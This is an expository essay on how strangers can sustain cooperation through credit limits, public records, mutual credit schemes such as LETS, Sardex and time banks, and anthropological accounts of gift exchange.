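Ana can raise Dan's limit without risking a larger overall loss than she did under the original limit. Each completed exchange leaves her better off by *b* − *c*, so if she raises his limit by at most (*b* − *c*)/*c* for each favor he returns, her earlier gains cover the extra risk. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, she can allow two more favors of debt each time. Dan still profits if he defaults.

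Estevez (2026), in *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting*, proposes a rule for money loans that removes the gain from repaying some loans before defaulting. Borrowers pay interest to cover the risk of default, and each repayment raises their limit by no more than the interest they have just paid. On a $100 loan with a 5% risk of default, the break-even interest is $5.26, so the limit can rise by at most $5.26. A borrower who always borrows the maximum would have to repay 14 loans to double the limit, and the interest paid by then would at least equal the extra credit.

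This makes repaying and then defaulting no more profitable than defaulting at once, but defaulting at once is still profitable. Estevez relies on sponsors to address that problem. A new borrower can join only if an existing member gives up part of their own credit. If Ana can borrow $200 and sponsors Dan for $50, she can then borrow only $150. Dan can divide his $50 among ten false accounts, but together they can't borrow more than $50. If he defaults on all of it, Ana can't get that $50 back, so she has a reason to be careful about whom she sponsors.

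The design relies on a first group of trusted accounts that supply the original credit, and Estevez leaves open what happens if sponsors collude.

### A public count of defections

Strangers could also cooperate without debts or tokens if everyone could see how often each person had defected. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study one such rule in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player starts with a count of zero, which rises by one with every defection and occasionally by mistake. A player's record is good while the count is below a threshold, *K*. Two players who meet cooperate only if both have good records.

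A justified defection counts against a person's record just as a selfish one does. Suppose Ana is one defection away from losing her good record and meets someone with a bad one. Under the rule, she should defect, although this will ruin her own record. She will follow the rule only if cooperating with a defector would leave her even worse off.

To make this precise, set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, and the cooperator gets −*l*. If a share μ of players have good records, Ana can expect about μ/(1 − μ) more rounds of mutual cooperation before she meets another bad record. She will defect now only if this is no more than *l*, so the share of cooperators can't exceed *l*/(1 + *l*). Players with good records must also resist the temptation, *g*, to defect against each other. When players live long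 and mistakes are rare, Clark and colleagues show that the rule can sustain cooperation if

*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, for example, the condition holds, and up to 71% of players can cooperate. A player must therefore lose much more by being the only cooperator than by cooperating with another cooperator instead of defecting. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, where joining in is much less dangerous when others do too.

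The donation game never meets this condition, because *g* and *l* both equal *c*/(*b* − *c*), and *l*/(1 + *l*) is always smaller than *l*. For Ana and Ben, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, *g* is 1/2 but would have to be below 1/3. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 also fail, since *g* is 1 and *l* is 1/2. Clark and colleagues find that in the donation game, no rule based only on players' own past actions can robustly sustain cooperation among strangers. A public record that also showed whether each partner had deserved help could do better, but someone would have to know the partners' histories, and their partners' histories in turn.

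Even where the condition holds, the rule depends on people keeping the same identity. Everyone starts with a good record, so a player who has lost theirs could regain it by rejoining under a new name.

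## Mutual credit: who bears the debts that are not repaid

In a mutual credit scheme, a member who receives a favor owes the group rather than the person who did it. Ana can help Ben today and get help from Cleo next month, and nobody has to find a chain of people who trust each other. But if Ben never repays, the loss can fall on people who would never have lent him anything.

The best-known schemes of this kind are local exchange trading systems (LETS), a name that dates from the 1980s. Members use a directory to list what they offer and what they want, and buyers and sellers agree on prices themselves. After each trade, a bookkeeper adds the price to the seller's account and subtracts it from the buyer's. Every account starts at zero and usually carries no interest, so a new member can buy before selling anything.

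The table follows a scheme with three members.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana mends Ben's fence for 10 credits | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo cuts Ana's hair for 6 | +4 | −10 | +6 | 0 |
| Ben bakes a cake for Cleo for 6 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben leaves without repaying | +4 | gone | 0 | +4 |
| Ana and Cleo split his debt | +2 | gone | −2 | 0 |

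When Ben leaves, Ana still has 4 credits, but nobody owes the group any work. If the group does nothing, she may be unable to spend them, or she may spend them with Cleo, who then has the same problem. If Ana and Cleo split Ben's debt, Cleo takes on half of it although she never did any work for Ben.

### Why sellers have little reason to check buyers

Say a favor is priced at one credit, takes 1 unit of effort to give and is worth 3 units to the receiver. If Ana and Ben keep a private ledger, helping him benefits her on average only if the chance that he will repay her is more than one in three. In a LETS with 100 members who share losses equally, she can spend her credit with any member. Even if she knows Ben will never repay, she receives a favor worth 3, puts in 1 unit of effort, and her share of his debt is worth 0.03, so she comes out 1.97 ahead.

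Schraven (2001), in *Mutual Credit Systems and the Commons Problem*, compares unpaid debts in a LETS to overgrazing on common land. A shepherd who adds a sheep keeps all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage to the pasture. In a LETS, the shared resource is members' confidence that their credits will buy something. Buyers weaken it by running up debts they may not repay, and the sellers, who are best placed to notice, profit from the sale. In a credit network, by contrast, those who chose to trust the defaulter bear the loss.

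If each member can owe up to 50 credits, ten defaulters out of 100 members can leave 500 credits unpaid, or about 5.6 for each remaining member. Ana can't reduce that total by choosing her customers carefully, but she can limit her loss in a collapse by refusing to work once she has a certain number of credits.

### Limits, open accounts, sanctions and charges

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified features common to communities that share land, water or fisheries without ruining them. Schraven applied her findings to mutual credit.

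The first remedy is to limit each member's debt to the value of the work they can be expected to supply. The group's total debt then can't exceed the work expected of its members. A single limit for everyone doesn't achieve this, because a plumber might work off a debt of 100 credits in a day, while someone whose services nobody wants might never repay it. The Talente LETS in Innsbruck, where Schraven interviewed members, had a single limit, but members who couldn't find customers could repay their debts by working for the administration.

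Many LETS also publish every member's balance and turnover, so sellers can check a buyer's account before trading. A seller loses little from a single bad debt, but members still have some reason to check, because those who learn too late that a scheme is failing are left with credits they can't spend. Schraven expects people to follow the rules as long as they see that others do.

Penalties can start with gossip or a refusal to trade, and become fines or expulsion if a member keeps breaking the rules. The milder ones work best among people who know each other, so an unemployed newcomer with friends in the group may be a better risk than an investment banker with none. Schraven thinks that growth makes a scheme more stable at first, because members have more to buy and more people to face if they default, but less stable once news of a default no longer reaches everyone.

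The administration can also charge members for holding credits, which encourages them to spend. If it reduces debts at the same rate, all balances move toward zero and still add up to zero. At 2% a month, balances of +100 and −100 become about +78 and −78 after a year. Less debt can then go unpaid, but this is partly because the debtor has been let off 22 credits at the creditor's expense, which rewards members who take more than they give.

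When members do default, Schraven suggests a communal tax that takes a share of the loss from every account. But members may leave to avoid it. Suppose defaulters owe 120 credits and 20 members remain, so the tax is 6 each. If five members with empty accounts value future trading at less than 6, they are better off leaving, and the tax rises to 8. If another five value it at less than 8, they leave too, and the last ten owe 12 each. Schraven recommends acting early, while members still have a lot of future trade to lose. Once people expect the scheme to end, trade can stop immediately, just as players in a repeated game who know which round is the last have no reason to help in earlier ones.

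### Baytown's missing debts

*The Problem Of Over-Accumulation* (Jackson, 1997) describes an Australian scheme under the pseudonym Baytown LETS, which published its final accounts in late 1994. The founder kept the scheme's books by hand for most of its existence. At first, when a member left, the founder removed that person's page, along with any debt on it.

| Accounts | Number | Combined balance in green dollars |
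|---|---|---|
| Members in credit | 14 | +2,654 |
| Members in debt | 3 | −263 |
| Administration and community accounts | 2 | −291 |
| Total | 19 | +2,100 |

The total should have been zero. Jackson attributes the surplus to the missing pages and perhaps some arithmetic errors. Members had claims to 2,654 green dollars' worth of work, but the members in debt owed only a tenth of that. The two administrative accounts couldn't do any work. A member who wanted to spend credits would probably have asked someone who was also in credit and wanted to spend before doing more work.

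Keeping the missing pages would have shown the problem earlier but wouldn't have brought back the people who owed the work. To make members' balances add up to zero, the scheme would have had to charge each of its 17 member accounts about 141 green dollars. That would have wiped out six of the 14 positive balances.

Newer members bore much of the loss. The eight newest member accounts held 1,597 green dollars, twice as much as the nine oldest. Jackson suggests that newcomers wanted to earn before they spent, so they did work for older members and took over claims that nobody had to honor. A default can therefore hurt people who joined after the defaulter left.

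Jackson also surveyed members of three other schemes, two in New Zealand in 1993 and one in Australia in 1996. Jackson labels their balances as averages but describes adding them together, so the table lists them as totals.

| Scheme | Members | Responses | Combined balance | Balance per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Hills, Australia | about 450 | 60 | +11,780 | +196 |
| WEBS, New Zealand | about 450 | 81 | +5,632 | +70 |
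| PEBS, New Zealand | about 60 | 42 | +38 | +1 |

Jackson sees these surpluses as signs of a wider problem, that people earn credits they can't spend. But members who owed the group may have been less willing to answer the surveys. The surplus almost disappeared in the smallest scheme, where 70% of members responded, while fewer than 20% responded in the two large schemes. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the surplus came from unpaid debts.

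### Members who were afraid to owe

Unpaid debts are a problem for a LETS, but so is too little debt, because one member can have credits only if another owes them. *LETS get real* (Aldridge and Patterson, 2002) examined the complete accounts of a LETS that the local council in Hounslow, west London, had set up to reduce poverty. Over 30 months, 53% of its 130 members never traded and only ten made more than ten trades. Five accounts made up 43% of all trading.

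Many members were reluctant to go into debt, even though it carried no interest. One, who lived on a tight budget, compared owing 100 credits for a waistcoat to having another overdraft. Others sold things but couldn't find a plumber or childminder to spend their credits on, so some stopped trading. Members also hesitated to let strangers into their homes. Publishing balances doesn't help with this, because a balance shows whether people have repaid their debts, not whether they do good work or are safe to have in the house.

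The scheme did help some people who would have struggled with private ledgers. A man with learning and speech difficulties cooked for a lunch club and could spend the credits he earned on lifts and haircuts from other members. But the club closed soon after the health authority stopped paying its organizer.

Trading was low across the country. Aldridge and Patterson calculated from a national survey that annual turnover was about £64.50 per member. This counts each trade once as spending and once as income, so the average member bought only about £32 of goods and services a year. Someone allowed to owe £100 could therefore leave with about three years' worth of average purchases. A person who cared only about the goods would have little reason to stay and repay.

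### When an important member leaves

A member who owes nothing can also disrupt a scheme by leaving. In *Transaction network analysis for studying Local Exchange Trading Systems (LETS)*, Fraňková, Fousek and colleagues (2014) studied all 1,347 trades recorded over two years in RozLEŤSe, a LETS in the Czech city of Brno. Of its 134 accounts, 89 had traded at least once. These formed a single connected network, but seven members accounted for more than 85% of the value traded.

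Only 28% of that value changed hands among these seven, so they weren't a closed group, but the other members depended on them. The researchers recalculated everyone's balance as if the most important member had never traded. Another very active member, who had earned much of their income from the first, could then no longer keep their balance near zero. When the researchers removed that member too, two more accounts fell into deficit and another built up a surplus.

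The calculation doesn't allow for people looking for new customers, as they would in reality, but it still illustrates a weakness of limits based on expected work. A member may borrow a reasonable amount, intending to repay it, and then lose their only customer, which a limit set when they joined won't reflect.

### Sardex: credit for businesses

Sardex, a mutual credit scheme in Sardinia, began in 2010, when banks were cutting back lending after the financial crisis. It serves mainly small and medium-sized businesses. One Sardex credit equals one euro, but members can't exchange credits for euros.

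Littera, Sartori and colleagues (2017), in *From an Idea to a Scalable Working Model*, explain that the operating company sets each business's credit line using checked information such as its history, size and turnover. When a business joins, it also signs a contract to supply a certain value of goods or services. The credit line depends on this commitment, which makes it close to the limit Schraven recommends. Employees of member businesses can hold credits, but in the scheme's early years they couldn't go into debt.

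Businesses must charge the same prices in credits as in euros. Brokers introduce buyers to sellers, which can help a business in debt find customers. Littera and colleagues, who include one of the founders, report that the online marketplace produced very few trades at first and that members needed personal help before they could trade with confidence.

A business that wants to leave must first bring its balance to zero, by selling to other members if it owes credits or spending any credits it holds. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would leave a debt like Baytown's. But a bankrupt business can't sell enough to get back to zero, and a dishonest one may stop trading without settling its debt.

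### Payments that come full circle

Mutual credit works best when payments form cycles, like the circle of favors among Ana, Ben and Cleo that private ledgers couldn't settle. Businesses that pay each other in a circle can keep trading without any of them ending up with a large debt or surplus.

In 2013 and 2014, the Sardex network had 1,477 businesses. It contained more cycles, or chains of payments that led back to the first business, than expected by chance given how many customers and suppliers each business had. Businesses in more cycles tended to keep their balances closer to zero. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of two-business cycles went with a 14% smaller average imbalance. For cycles of four or five businesses, the same increase went with an imbalance about 30% smaller. Chains that didn't close went with larger imbalances.

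These cycles are patterns of trade within a year, not individual credits traced from account to account. The relationship doesn't prove that cycles prevent imbalances, since a well-run business might both trade widely and manage its balance carefully. A balance near zero doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of default. Over the two years, the share of businesses whose debt or surplus was more than 90% of their credit line fell by half, but that figure combines businesses that might not repay their debts with businesses that couldn't spend their surpluses.

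Trade between regions could make imbalances worse. Other Italian regions have their own circuits using Sardex's technology, and DW's *B2B cashless currency set to take on the world* reports caution about connecting them too freely. Some regions could keep selling more than they bought, while others ran up debts. Higher credit limits would only postpone the problem, just as they would between two neighbors when one always needs more help.

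### Sardex from 2022 to 2024

*Imitation and Heterogeneity Shape the Resilience of Community Currency Networks* (Ancona, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) analyzes all Sardex trades over three more recent years. Its balances are what each user received minus what they spent within a year, so they don't show what anyone owed in total. The core in the table consists of users connected by payments in both directions, directly or through other users.

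| Year | Users | Value traded | Businesses that received more than they spent | Users in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,649 | €60.2 million | 55% | about 9,400 |
| 2023 | 22,657 | €61.7 million | 58% | about 8,100 |
| 2024 | 13,704 | €55.7 million | 58% | about 7,200 |

Businesses as a group received almost exactly what they spent in 2022. More than half received more than they spent, so the rest must have had larger deficits on average. Only about 5% of businesses ended any of the three years within €50 of where they started.

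The jump in users in 2023 added little trade. That year, one account paid 9,922 consumers once each, an average of about €8. The share of all users with a positive balance rose from 45% to 68%, but many consumers never spent what they received. The core lost almost a quarter of its users in two years, although it still handled about 97% of the value traded. Ancona and colleagues interpret the smaller core as a sign that credits were circulating less well.

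About a third of those who traded in 2022 did not trade in 2023. In 2022, these 4,878 people and businesses received €2.9 million and spent €2.0 million. If many of them had spent on credit and disappeared, the group would have spent more than it received. Some may have been selling to pay off old debts, as the rules require, while others may have left credits unspent. Of those who left, 1,834 spent without selling anything in 2022, which is another possible sign of default. But they spent only €275,000, less than 0.5% of the value traded that year, and some were probably using up earlier earnings.

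Default rates for Sardex are hard to find, and so are those for WIR, the Swiss scheme that inspired it. WIR began in 1934 with 300 businesses and individuals. According to Monneta's *WIR Bank Switzerland*, it had 50,000 small and medium-sized businesses and a turnover of 1.43 billion Swiss francs in 2013. It has a banking licence and makes loans. Its long survival suggests that defaults have remained manageable, but doesn't show how large they have been or how far its members' honesty depends on ordinary bank checks.

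### Would self-interested members repay?

Schraven warns that we can't tell from the record of LETS whether mutual credit would work among self-interested people, because members have mostly joined out of conviction. In Hounslow, two friends recorded favors that they would have done for each other anyway, partly to keep the scheme going. Such trades make a scheme look more useful than it is, and people who make them may repay debts that a selfish member would abandon. But conviction wasn't everyone's main motive. Of the Hounslow members whom Aldridge and Patterson interviewed, 89% saw the scheme as another way to create work for themselves, and none said they were satisfied with how much they traded.

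Baytown collapsed even though its members probably weren't especially selfish. Purely self-interested agents would have had even less reason to repay under the same rules. But Baytown didn't keep track of what members owed when they left, so its failure is little evidence of how such agents would behave with accurate records, suitable limits and a penalty for default.

Sardex is a better test, since businesses join largely to make money and have more to lose. In 2022, the average business spent about €9,400 in credits, compared with the roughly £32 a year that the average British LETS member had spent. Even a selfish business should repay if its credit line is small compared with the profit it expects from future trade. But a business that is about to close has no future trade to protect, so how much it can exploit other members depends on the contract and on how much the operator let it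 borrow. Littera and colleagues also found that trust and a wish to support the island's economy helped Sardex grow, so its members' behavior isn't purely self-interested.

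## Time banks: credit that is earned and not spent

A time bank is a mutual credit scheme that measures work in hours instead of money. An hour's work earns one credit, whether the job is repairing a computer or running an errand, and the credit buys an hour of any other member's time. The American law professor Edgar Cahn launched the best-known version in the 1980s. In *Timebanking, co-production and normative principles*, Clement, Holbrook and colleagues (2017) explain that Cahn wanted to reward the caring and neighborly work that markets ignore, and to treat poor, old or ill people as able to contribute.

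The equal-hour rule saves members from arguing about what a favor is worth, but it also prevents them from earning more credits per hour for scarce help. Panther (2012), in *It ain't what you do (It's the way that you do it)*, studied a time bank in Steelwear, Panther's name for a poor inner-city district in the north of England. Its members wanted gardeners and decorators, but people who could sell their skills for pounds rarely offered them for credits. Panther expects that any professional who did so would soon have more credits than they could use.

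### More savers than debtors

Some people expect time bank members to take help and give none. In *Key Indicators of Time Bank Participation*, Collom (2012) proposes several measures that coordinators can calculate from their records, including how many members are active each quarter, how many partners each member has, and how far each balance is from zero. Collom's example is a time bank in Portland, Maine, that ran from 2002 to 2006 and had 319 members over that time.

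| Balance when the Portland time bank closed | Share of members |
|---|---|
| More than two hours in debt | 13% |
| Within two hours of zero | 42% |
| More than two hours in credit | 45% |

The largest debtors tended to be organizations that received more help than they could give. In the middle group, a balance near zero may reflect little trading rather than equal giving and receiving. About half the members gave and received four hours or less in total per quarter, and nearly half traded with only one other member. Low activity is common elsewhere too. *Psychological Factors Influencing the Use and Development of Complementary Currencies* (Smith and Lewis, 2016) reports that the Dane County Timebank in the United States had 2,250 registered members in 2015 but only 200 active accounts.

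Collom had earlier analyzed 87 months of exchanges at a larger American time bank, with 950 members in all. Elderly members were as active as everyone else. They also traded with each other less than expected, so they weren't a separate circle. These findings count against the idea that elderly members were passive recipients, though they don't show that they gave as much as they received.

At Steelwear, about three-quarters of individual members were in credit, one of them by 853 hours. A few organizations held most of the matching debts. Over one year, 17% of individual members earned at least ten hours more than they spent, while 13% spent at least ten hours more than they earned. Panther considered whether this second group were free riders and found mostly other explanations. One woman was housebound, another was busy with young children, and a third did not know her balance was negative.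 Some members were using up credits they had saved.

Most balances changed by fewer than 25 hours during the year, so the typical member gave and received similar amounts while holding a positive balance. When one active member's balance fell below zero, she worked for the time bank's food co-op until it was positive again.

### The broken chain

Time banks often describe their exchanges as a circle in which everyone gives to one person and receives from another. Panther found few such circles among Steelwear's individual members and suggests that help may instead pass along a broken chain. The people in the middle give and receive about equally, the person at one end mostly gives, and the person at the other mostly receives.

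Suppose Ana helps Ben, Ben helps Cleo and Cleo helps Dan, an hour each time. Each round, Ana gains an hour of credit, Dan goes an hour further into debt, and Ben and Cleo stay at zero. If nobody may owe more than three hours, Dan has to stop asking for help after three rounds. Cleo can no longer earn credit from him, but she can accept three more hours from Ben while Ana keeps helping Ben. Cleo then reaches her limit, and Ben can accept three more hours from Ana before he reaches his. The exchanges stop with Ana nine hours in credit and the other three each owing three hours. If Ana then gets an hour's help from Dan, he can accept another hour from Cleo, which lets her accept one from Ben, and Ben one from Ana.

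Panther speculates that a mixture of givers and receivers might help keep a time bank stable. That seems possible as long as the givers never want their hours back. Their credits then record gifts, and it doesn't matter that nobody could repay them. But if the givers are saving for old age, many may try to spend their credits at the same time, when fewer of them can work.

### Why members don't ask

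Clement and colleagues, citing Panther, report that 52% of respondents to Panther's questionnaire approached time banking as ordinary volunteering. They also cite an earlier finding by Collom that altruistic members provided twice as many services as others. But when Panther asked members to choose a description of what they did, 67% chose friends or neighbors helping each other out, 21% chose something like paid work, and only 8% chose charity. Many people who think of themselves as volunteers may still expect help when they need it.

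Collom (2007), in *The Motivations, Engagement, Satisfaction, Outcomes, and Demographics of Time Bank Participants*, surveyed another American time bank, with similar results. Of its 505 individual members, 233 responded. About 75% wanted to receive more help and 56% wanted to give more, while fewer than 10% preferred only to give. Yet 59% said that their participation was limited because other members didn't call them. Many members were apparently willing to help and wanted help, but were waiting for someone else to ask. The survey may understate how reluctant people are to ask for help, because saying that one would like more is easier than phoning a stranger.

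Some Steelwear members couldn't think of anything they needed. Others were saving their credits for emergencies. One woman had spent many hours helping another member's children with their homework, and when she broke her leg, she used her credits for pet care, lifts and housework. Another member had plenty of credits and wanted some decorating done, but felt it was too big a job to ask for.

The time bank also encouraged saving. Its staff feared that newcomers might spend credits and then leave, so they urged them to earn before they spent. Both members and staff associated a negative balance with owing money. The annual award for the star member went to the woman who had earned the most credits, although she rarely spent any and never traded with another individual. Encouraging members to earn first guarded against default, the main danger in a LETS, but made it harder for credits to circulate.

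Rewarding high balances can also attract people who care mainly about the score. Kash and colleagues mention SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lend computing power to the search for extraterrestrial life. Some volunteers returned fake results to climb its ranking of contributors.

The records are incomplete. In Collom's survey, 44% of members had at least once failed to report hours they had worked. At Steelwear, people often thanked a helper with an unrecorded snack or small gift, partly because the smallest unit was a whole hour. Some members had therefore given or repaid more than their balances showed.

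### What the baby-sitting co-op adds

The shortage and later glut of coupons at the Capitol Hill baby-sitting co-op show how saving can affect a whole group. Sweeney and Sweeney (1977), who belonged to the co-op, used its story in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* to explain how a shortage of money can cause a recession.

Each new family received coupons for 20 hours of baby-sitting and had to return the same number when it left. A family with five hours of coupons was therefore 15 hours in debt, although it may not have felt indebted. Every family also gave the administration 14 hours of coupons a year as dues, and the administration saved some of these coupons. If it saved only a fifth, the average family would have lost almost three hours of coupons a year.

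Suppose an evening out costs one coupon and each of ten families wants to keep four in reserve. With 50 coupons, ten are free to circulate. With 40, every family can end up holding four, and trade stops. They would all be glad to baby-sit, but nobody can earn a fifth coupon until another family dips into its reserve. A time bank has this problem from the first day if everyone starts at zero and refuses to go below it.

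In Slate, the economist Paul Krugman writes that the members, most of them lawyers, first tried requiring every couple to go out at least twice a month. That didn't help, so the co-op began to give newcomers 30 hours while still asking for only 20 back. The co-op itself took on a debt this way, as the organizations did at Steelwear. But every family that joined and later left added ten hours of coupons to the total, which helps explain the glut that followed.

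But more trade isn't always better. *Monetary Paradoxes of Baby-Sitting Cooperatives* (Zaman, 2021) models families whose need for a sitter in any period may be high, low or zero, and who must balance what they give and receive by a known final date. Each family's choices depend on how easy it expects it will be to find a sitter, and more than one expectation can prove correct.

Suppose that in each period 20% of families have a high need for a sitter, 40% have a low need and 40% have none. If everyone expects sitters to be easy to find, only families with a high need try to go out, and the rest offer to baby-sit. Every family with a high need then finds a sitter. If everyone expects sitters to be scarce, families with a low need also try to go out, and only those with no need offer to baby-sit. Twice as many families get an evening out, but a third of those with a high need can't find a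 sitter. If everyone expects coupons to be worthless, nobody baby-sits.

A time bank with few exchanges may therefore be serving its members well if they are saving their credits for when they really need help. But Zaman's families can start with as many coupons as they could ever need, so the result doesn't apply to a real shortage of coupons like the co-op's.

### Getting credits moving

Many time banks let members donate surplus credits to a community pool or directly to someone else. At Steelwear, the man who edited the newsletter regularly gave credits to a housebound woman, who could then ask for help without going further into debt. Donations let other members use credits that would otherwise go unspent. But they also turn the donor's loan of time into a gift, so they don't limit how much generous members give up.

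Limits on debt protect a time bank from people who take help and leave, but they don't help when members are afraid to owe anything. At Steelwear, the largest individual debt was 53.5 hours, a small fraction of the largest credit. A limit on credit would address the larger imbalance by requiring members to spend before they could earn more, but people who enjoy giving might stop reporting their hours. Krugman suggests that a co-op could lend coupons and charge less interest when trade is slow, but time banks already let members go into debt without interest, and many members still refuse to borrow.

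Credits that expire would give savers a reason to ask for help sooner. Like charges on LETS balances or debts that shrink between two partners, expiry weakens old claims. But it leaves the matching debts in place. Suppose Ana has ten credits, Ben owes ten hours, and Ana's credits expire. If Ben works off his debt by helping Cleo for ten hours, Cleo owes ten hours instead. The group's debt never disappears, because nobody holds the credits that would cancel it. The time bank must either cancel some debts or move the expired credits to a pool. Expiry would also hurt people who save for emergencies, such as the woman with the broken leg.

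Coordinators can help by asking on a member's behalf. Steelwear's broker looked for a suitable helper, phoned both people and recorded the exchange. If someone failed to turn up, the helper still earned a credit from the community pool. Using a broker makes it easier to accept help from a stranger, but the work is slow and someone has to pay for it. The Portland time bank closed when its host organization ran out of grant money. Timebanking UK (2025) reports that most coordinators still focus on matching people personally and that many doubt software could do it as well. They also sometimes limit requests to manage their workload and avoid burnout, which can hold back members who are willing to ask.

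Panther's comparison with Woolgone, a rural LETS, suggests that attitudes to debt matter too. Woolgone's organizers constantly told members to spend, and they gave people at their first meeting a blank check drawn on an organizer's own account. The figures cover one year of trade between individuals in each group.

| | Steelwear Time Bank | Woolgone LETS |
|---|---|---|
| Active individual members | 113 | 150 |
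| Share of individuals in credit | 76% | 45% |
| Average exchanges per member | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Average partners per member | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Members who exchanged help in both directions with the same person | 16% | 35% |

Woolgone set no official balance limits, yet its members traded about twice as much. They also met at popular monthly markets, had more in common, and arranged exchanges themselves, so their acceptance of debt can't explain all of the difference. But they were clearly willing to owe, so the reluctance at Steelwear probably isn't an unavoidable result of keeping accounts.

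### An agent that refuses to owe

An agent that helps whenever someone asks but never lets its own balance fall below zero can't exploit anyone. A CURE agent that makes no mistakes behaves much like this. Refusing to owe is harmless when two partners help each other at the same moment. But when favors come one at a time, the first always puts the receiver in debt, so two agents that refuse to owe can never start exchanging favors.

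In a larger group, such agents depend on others to go into debt. Suppose all members are equally likely to need help and to provide it, and everyone agrees to help when asked. Some members are willing to owe up to ten hours, and the rest refuse to owe anything. Let *m* be the number of hours the average member can still spend before reaching their own lower limit, which equals ten times the share of members who accept debt. In a large group, a share *m*/(*m* + 1) of needs is met in the long run.

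| Members who refuse to owe | Their average balance | Average balance of the others | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 91% |
| 50% | +5 | −5 | 83% |
| 90% | +1 | −9 | 50% |
| All | 0 | – | 0% |

Those who accept debt give as often as they receive in the long run, just as the others do, even though they look like takers in this table. They owe hours only because others can't have credit unless somebody is in debt. If the cautious members also insist on keeping three hours in reserve, trade stops once they make up about 77% of the group.

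An agent that never asks for anything does more damage. In a group of 100 where each member can owe ten hours, it can keep helping until it has earned 990 credits. By then the other 99 members have all reached their limits and can't even pay each other. The agent is blameless by the measure of selfishness, but it has given 990 hours and received none.

Kash and colleagues find that hoarding credits has much the same effect as removing them from the scheme, which an administrator can offset by issuing more. Hoarders can be useful when there are too many credits, because they keep working to earn them after others would have stopped. But the administrator has to notice the hoarding, judge how many credits to add, and deal with the excess if the hoarder starts spending.

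The agent could instead ask for help whenever its credit passes a set amount, or donate the surplus. It could also help without recording the favor, which would leave the other members' credit unchanged. This works as long as free help doesn't become so common that others stop working for credits.

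## When people keep count and when they give by need

People don't keep count of most favors. Parents feed their children without keeping a tally, friends only vaguely remember who paid for the last dinner, and even in time banks many members never spend the hours they have earned. An agent with a ledger therefore has to decide when to use it. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied how people decide when to keep count, and some of their findings are evidence against keeping a ledger at all.

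### Sahlins's three types of reciprocity

In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), Marshall Sahlins sorted exchanges into three types. In generalized reciprocity, people give without specifying what they should receive in return or when, and they keep giving even if they get nothing back. In balanced reciprocity, they swap things that custom treats as equal, with little or no delay. Negative reciprocity is the attempt to get something for nothing, by anything from haggling to theft.

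Sahlins argued that the type of reciprocity depends on social distance, measured mainly by kinship. In his account, people give freely within the household and close family, exchange evenly with others in their community, and take what they can from outsiders. He limited the claim to societies without a state.

The three types correspond roughly to different settings of a ledger. This is an interpretation, since Sahlins didn't describe them this way.

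| Type | Usual partners | Most a partner may owe | Time allowed for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized | Household and close kin | A great deal, or no limit | Indefinite |
| Balanced | Others in the community | About one exchange | Little or none |
| Negative | Outsiders | Nothing | None, because nobody lends |

A ledger is a poor model of generalized reciprocity. Even with a very high limit, a parent who kept one would eventually stop feeding a child who never repaid. In Sahlins's description, the giver doesn't stop, and people avoid reckoning up the debt. Need also matters more than past exchanges, so a sick brother may get far more than a healthy one with the same balance.

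Negative reciprocity doesn't fit either. An agent that lets nobody owe it anything is only being cautious, whereas Sahlins meant people who try to gain at the other's expense, through how much they take or, in haggling, through the price. Finally, an agent can raise a stranger's limit after a few fair exchanges, but prompt repayment can't change whether two people are related.

### Debts that keep people together

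The French sociologist Marcel Mauss studied the pressure to repay in *The Gift* (1925), using other people's reports from the Pacific, northwestern North America and elsewhere. He found that people in these societies were obliged to give, to receive and to return gifts. Groups as well as individuals exchanged gifts, and the exchanges built alliances along with wealth, so refusing a gift meant turning down a relationship. An agent that never lets itself owe anything would constantly break the obligation to receive.

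Settling up can weaken the ties that gifts create. Barter ends on the spot, so neither side has a reason to return. The anthropologist David Graeber contrasted "open" reciprocity, in which people keep no accounts because they expect to stay committed to each other, with a "closed" kind that ends when the two sides are even. He retold Laura Bohannan's account of the Tiv in Nigeria, among whom neighbors brought small gifts of food and expected something of nearly the same value later. Returning exactly the same value suggested that a person wanted nothing more to do with the giver.

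Among Maasai herders in East Africa, the word for repaying a loan of livestock means setting free or untying a knot, according to *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*.

So either partner can leave most easily when the balance is zero, even though that looks like the healthiest state of a ledger. But an outstanding debt gives only the creditor a reason to keep in touch. The debtor would gain by disappearing, as the members who left Baytown's scheme in debt did. Debts hold people together only where debtors care about the relationship or expect others to shame them for leaving.

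### Gifts that are too large to repay

Around Mount Hagen in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, men compete for standing through moka, an exchange of pigs and other valuables. A man who has received pigs should later give back more than he got, and the excess earns him prestige. His partner then has to give back even more. If the first gift is ten pigs and each return is a fifth larger than the last, the tenth return is about 62 pigs. Successful givers become "big men", leaders whose influence comes partly from the many people who owe them something.

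A limit on losses does not protect people who receive more than they can return. If Ana gives Ben 60 pigs and he can return only 20, a ledger of pigs shows a loss of 40 for Ana and none for Ben. Yet he may have to support her in disputes, work for her or defer to her in public. If Ana caps her losses, she only limits how much influence she can gain.

So far, the limit on what Ben owes has mainly stopped him from exploiting Ana. Ben needs that limit too, because it would let him turn down the last 40 pigs before he depends on her. However, refusing a gift in public can lower his standing. Sahlins thought that generous elders could create a more lasting hierarchy by putting many people in their debt. Leaders often have to keep giving to hold on to their rank, so their followers may gain food while losing independence.

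### Umbilical cords and debts

The strongest case against keeping accounts comes from the Maasai, who herd cattle in Kenya and Tanzania. They call one kind of partnership *osotua*, or umbilical cord. Many of these partnerships grow out of childhood friendships in which friends share food and small gifts. A partner may ask for livestock only when in real need, and only for as much as he needs. The other must give if he can. The gift creates no debt, and the Maasai consider it wrong even to use the verb "to pay" when talking about it.

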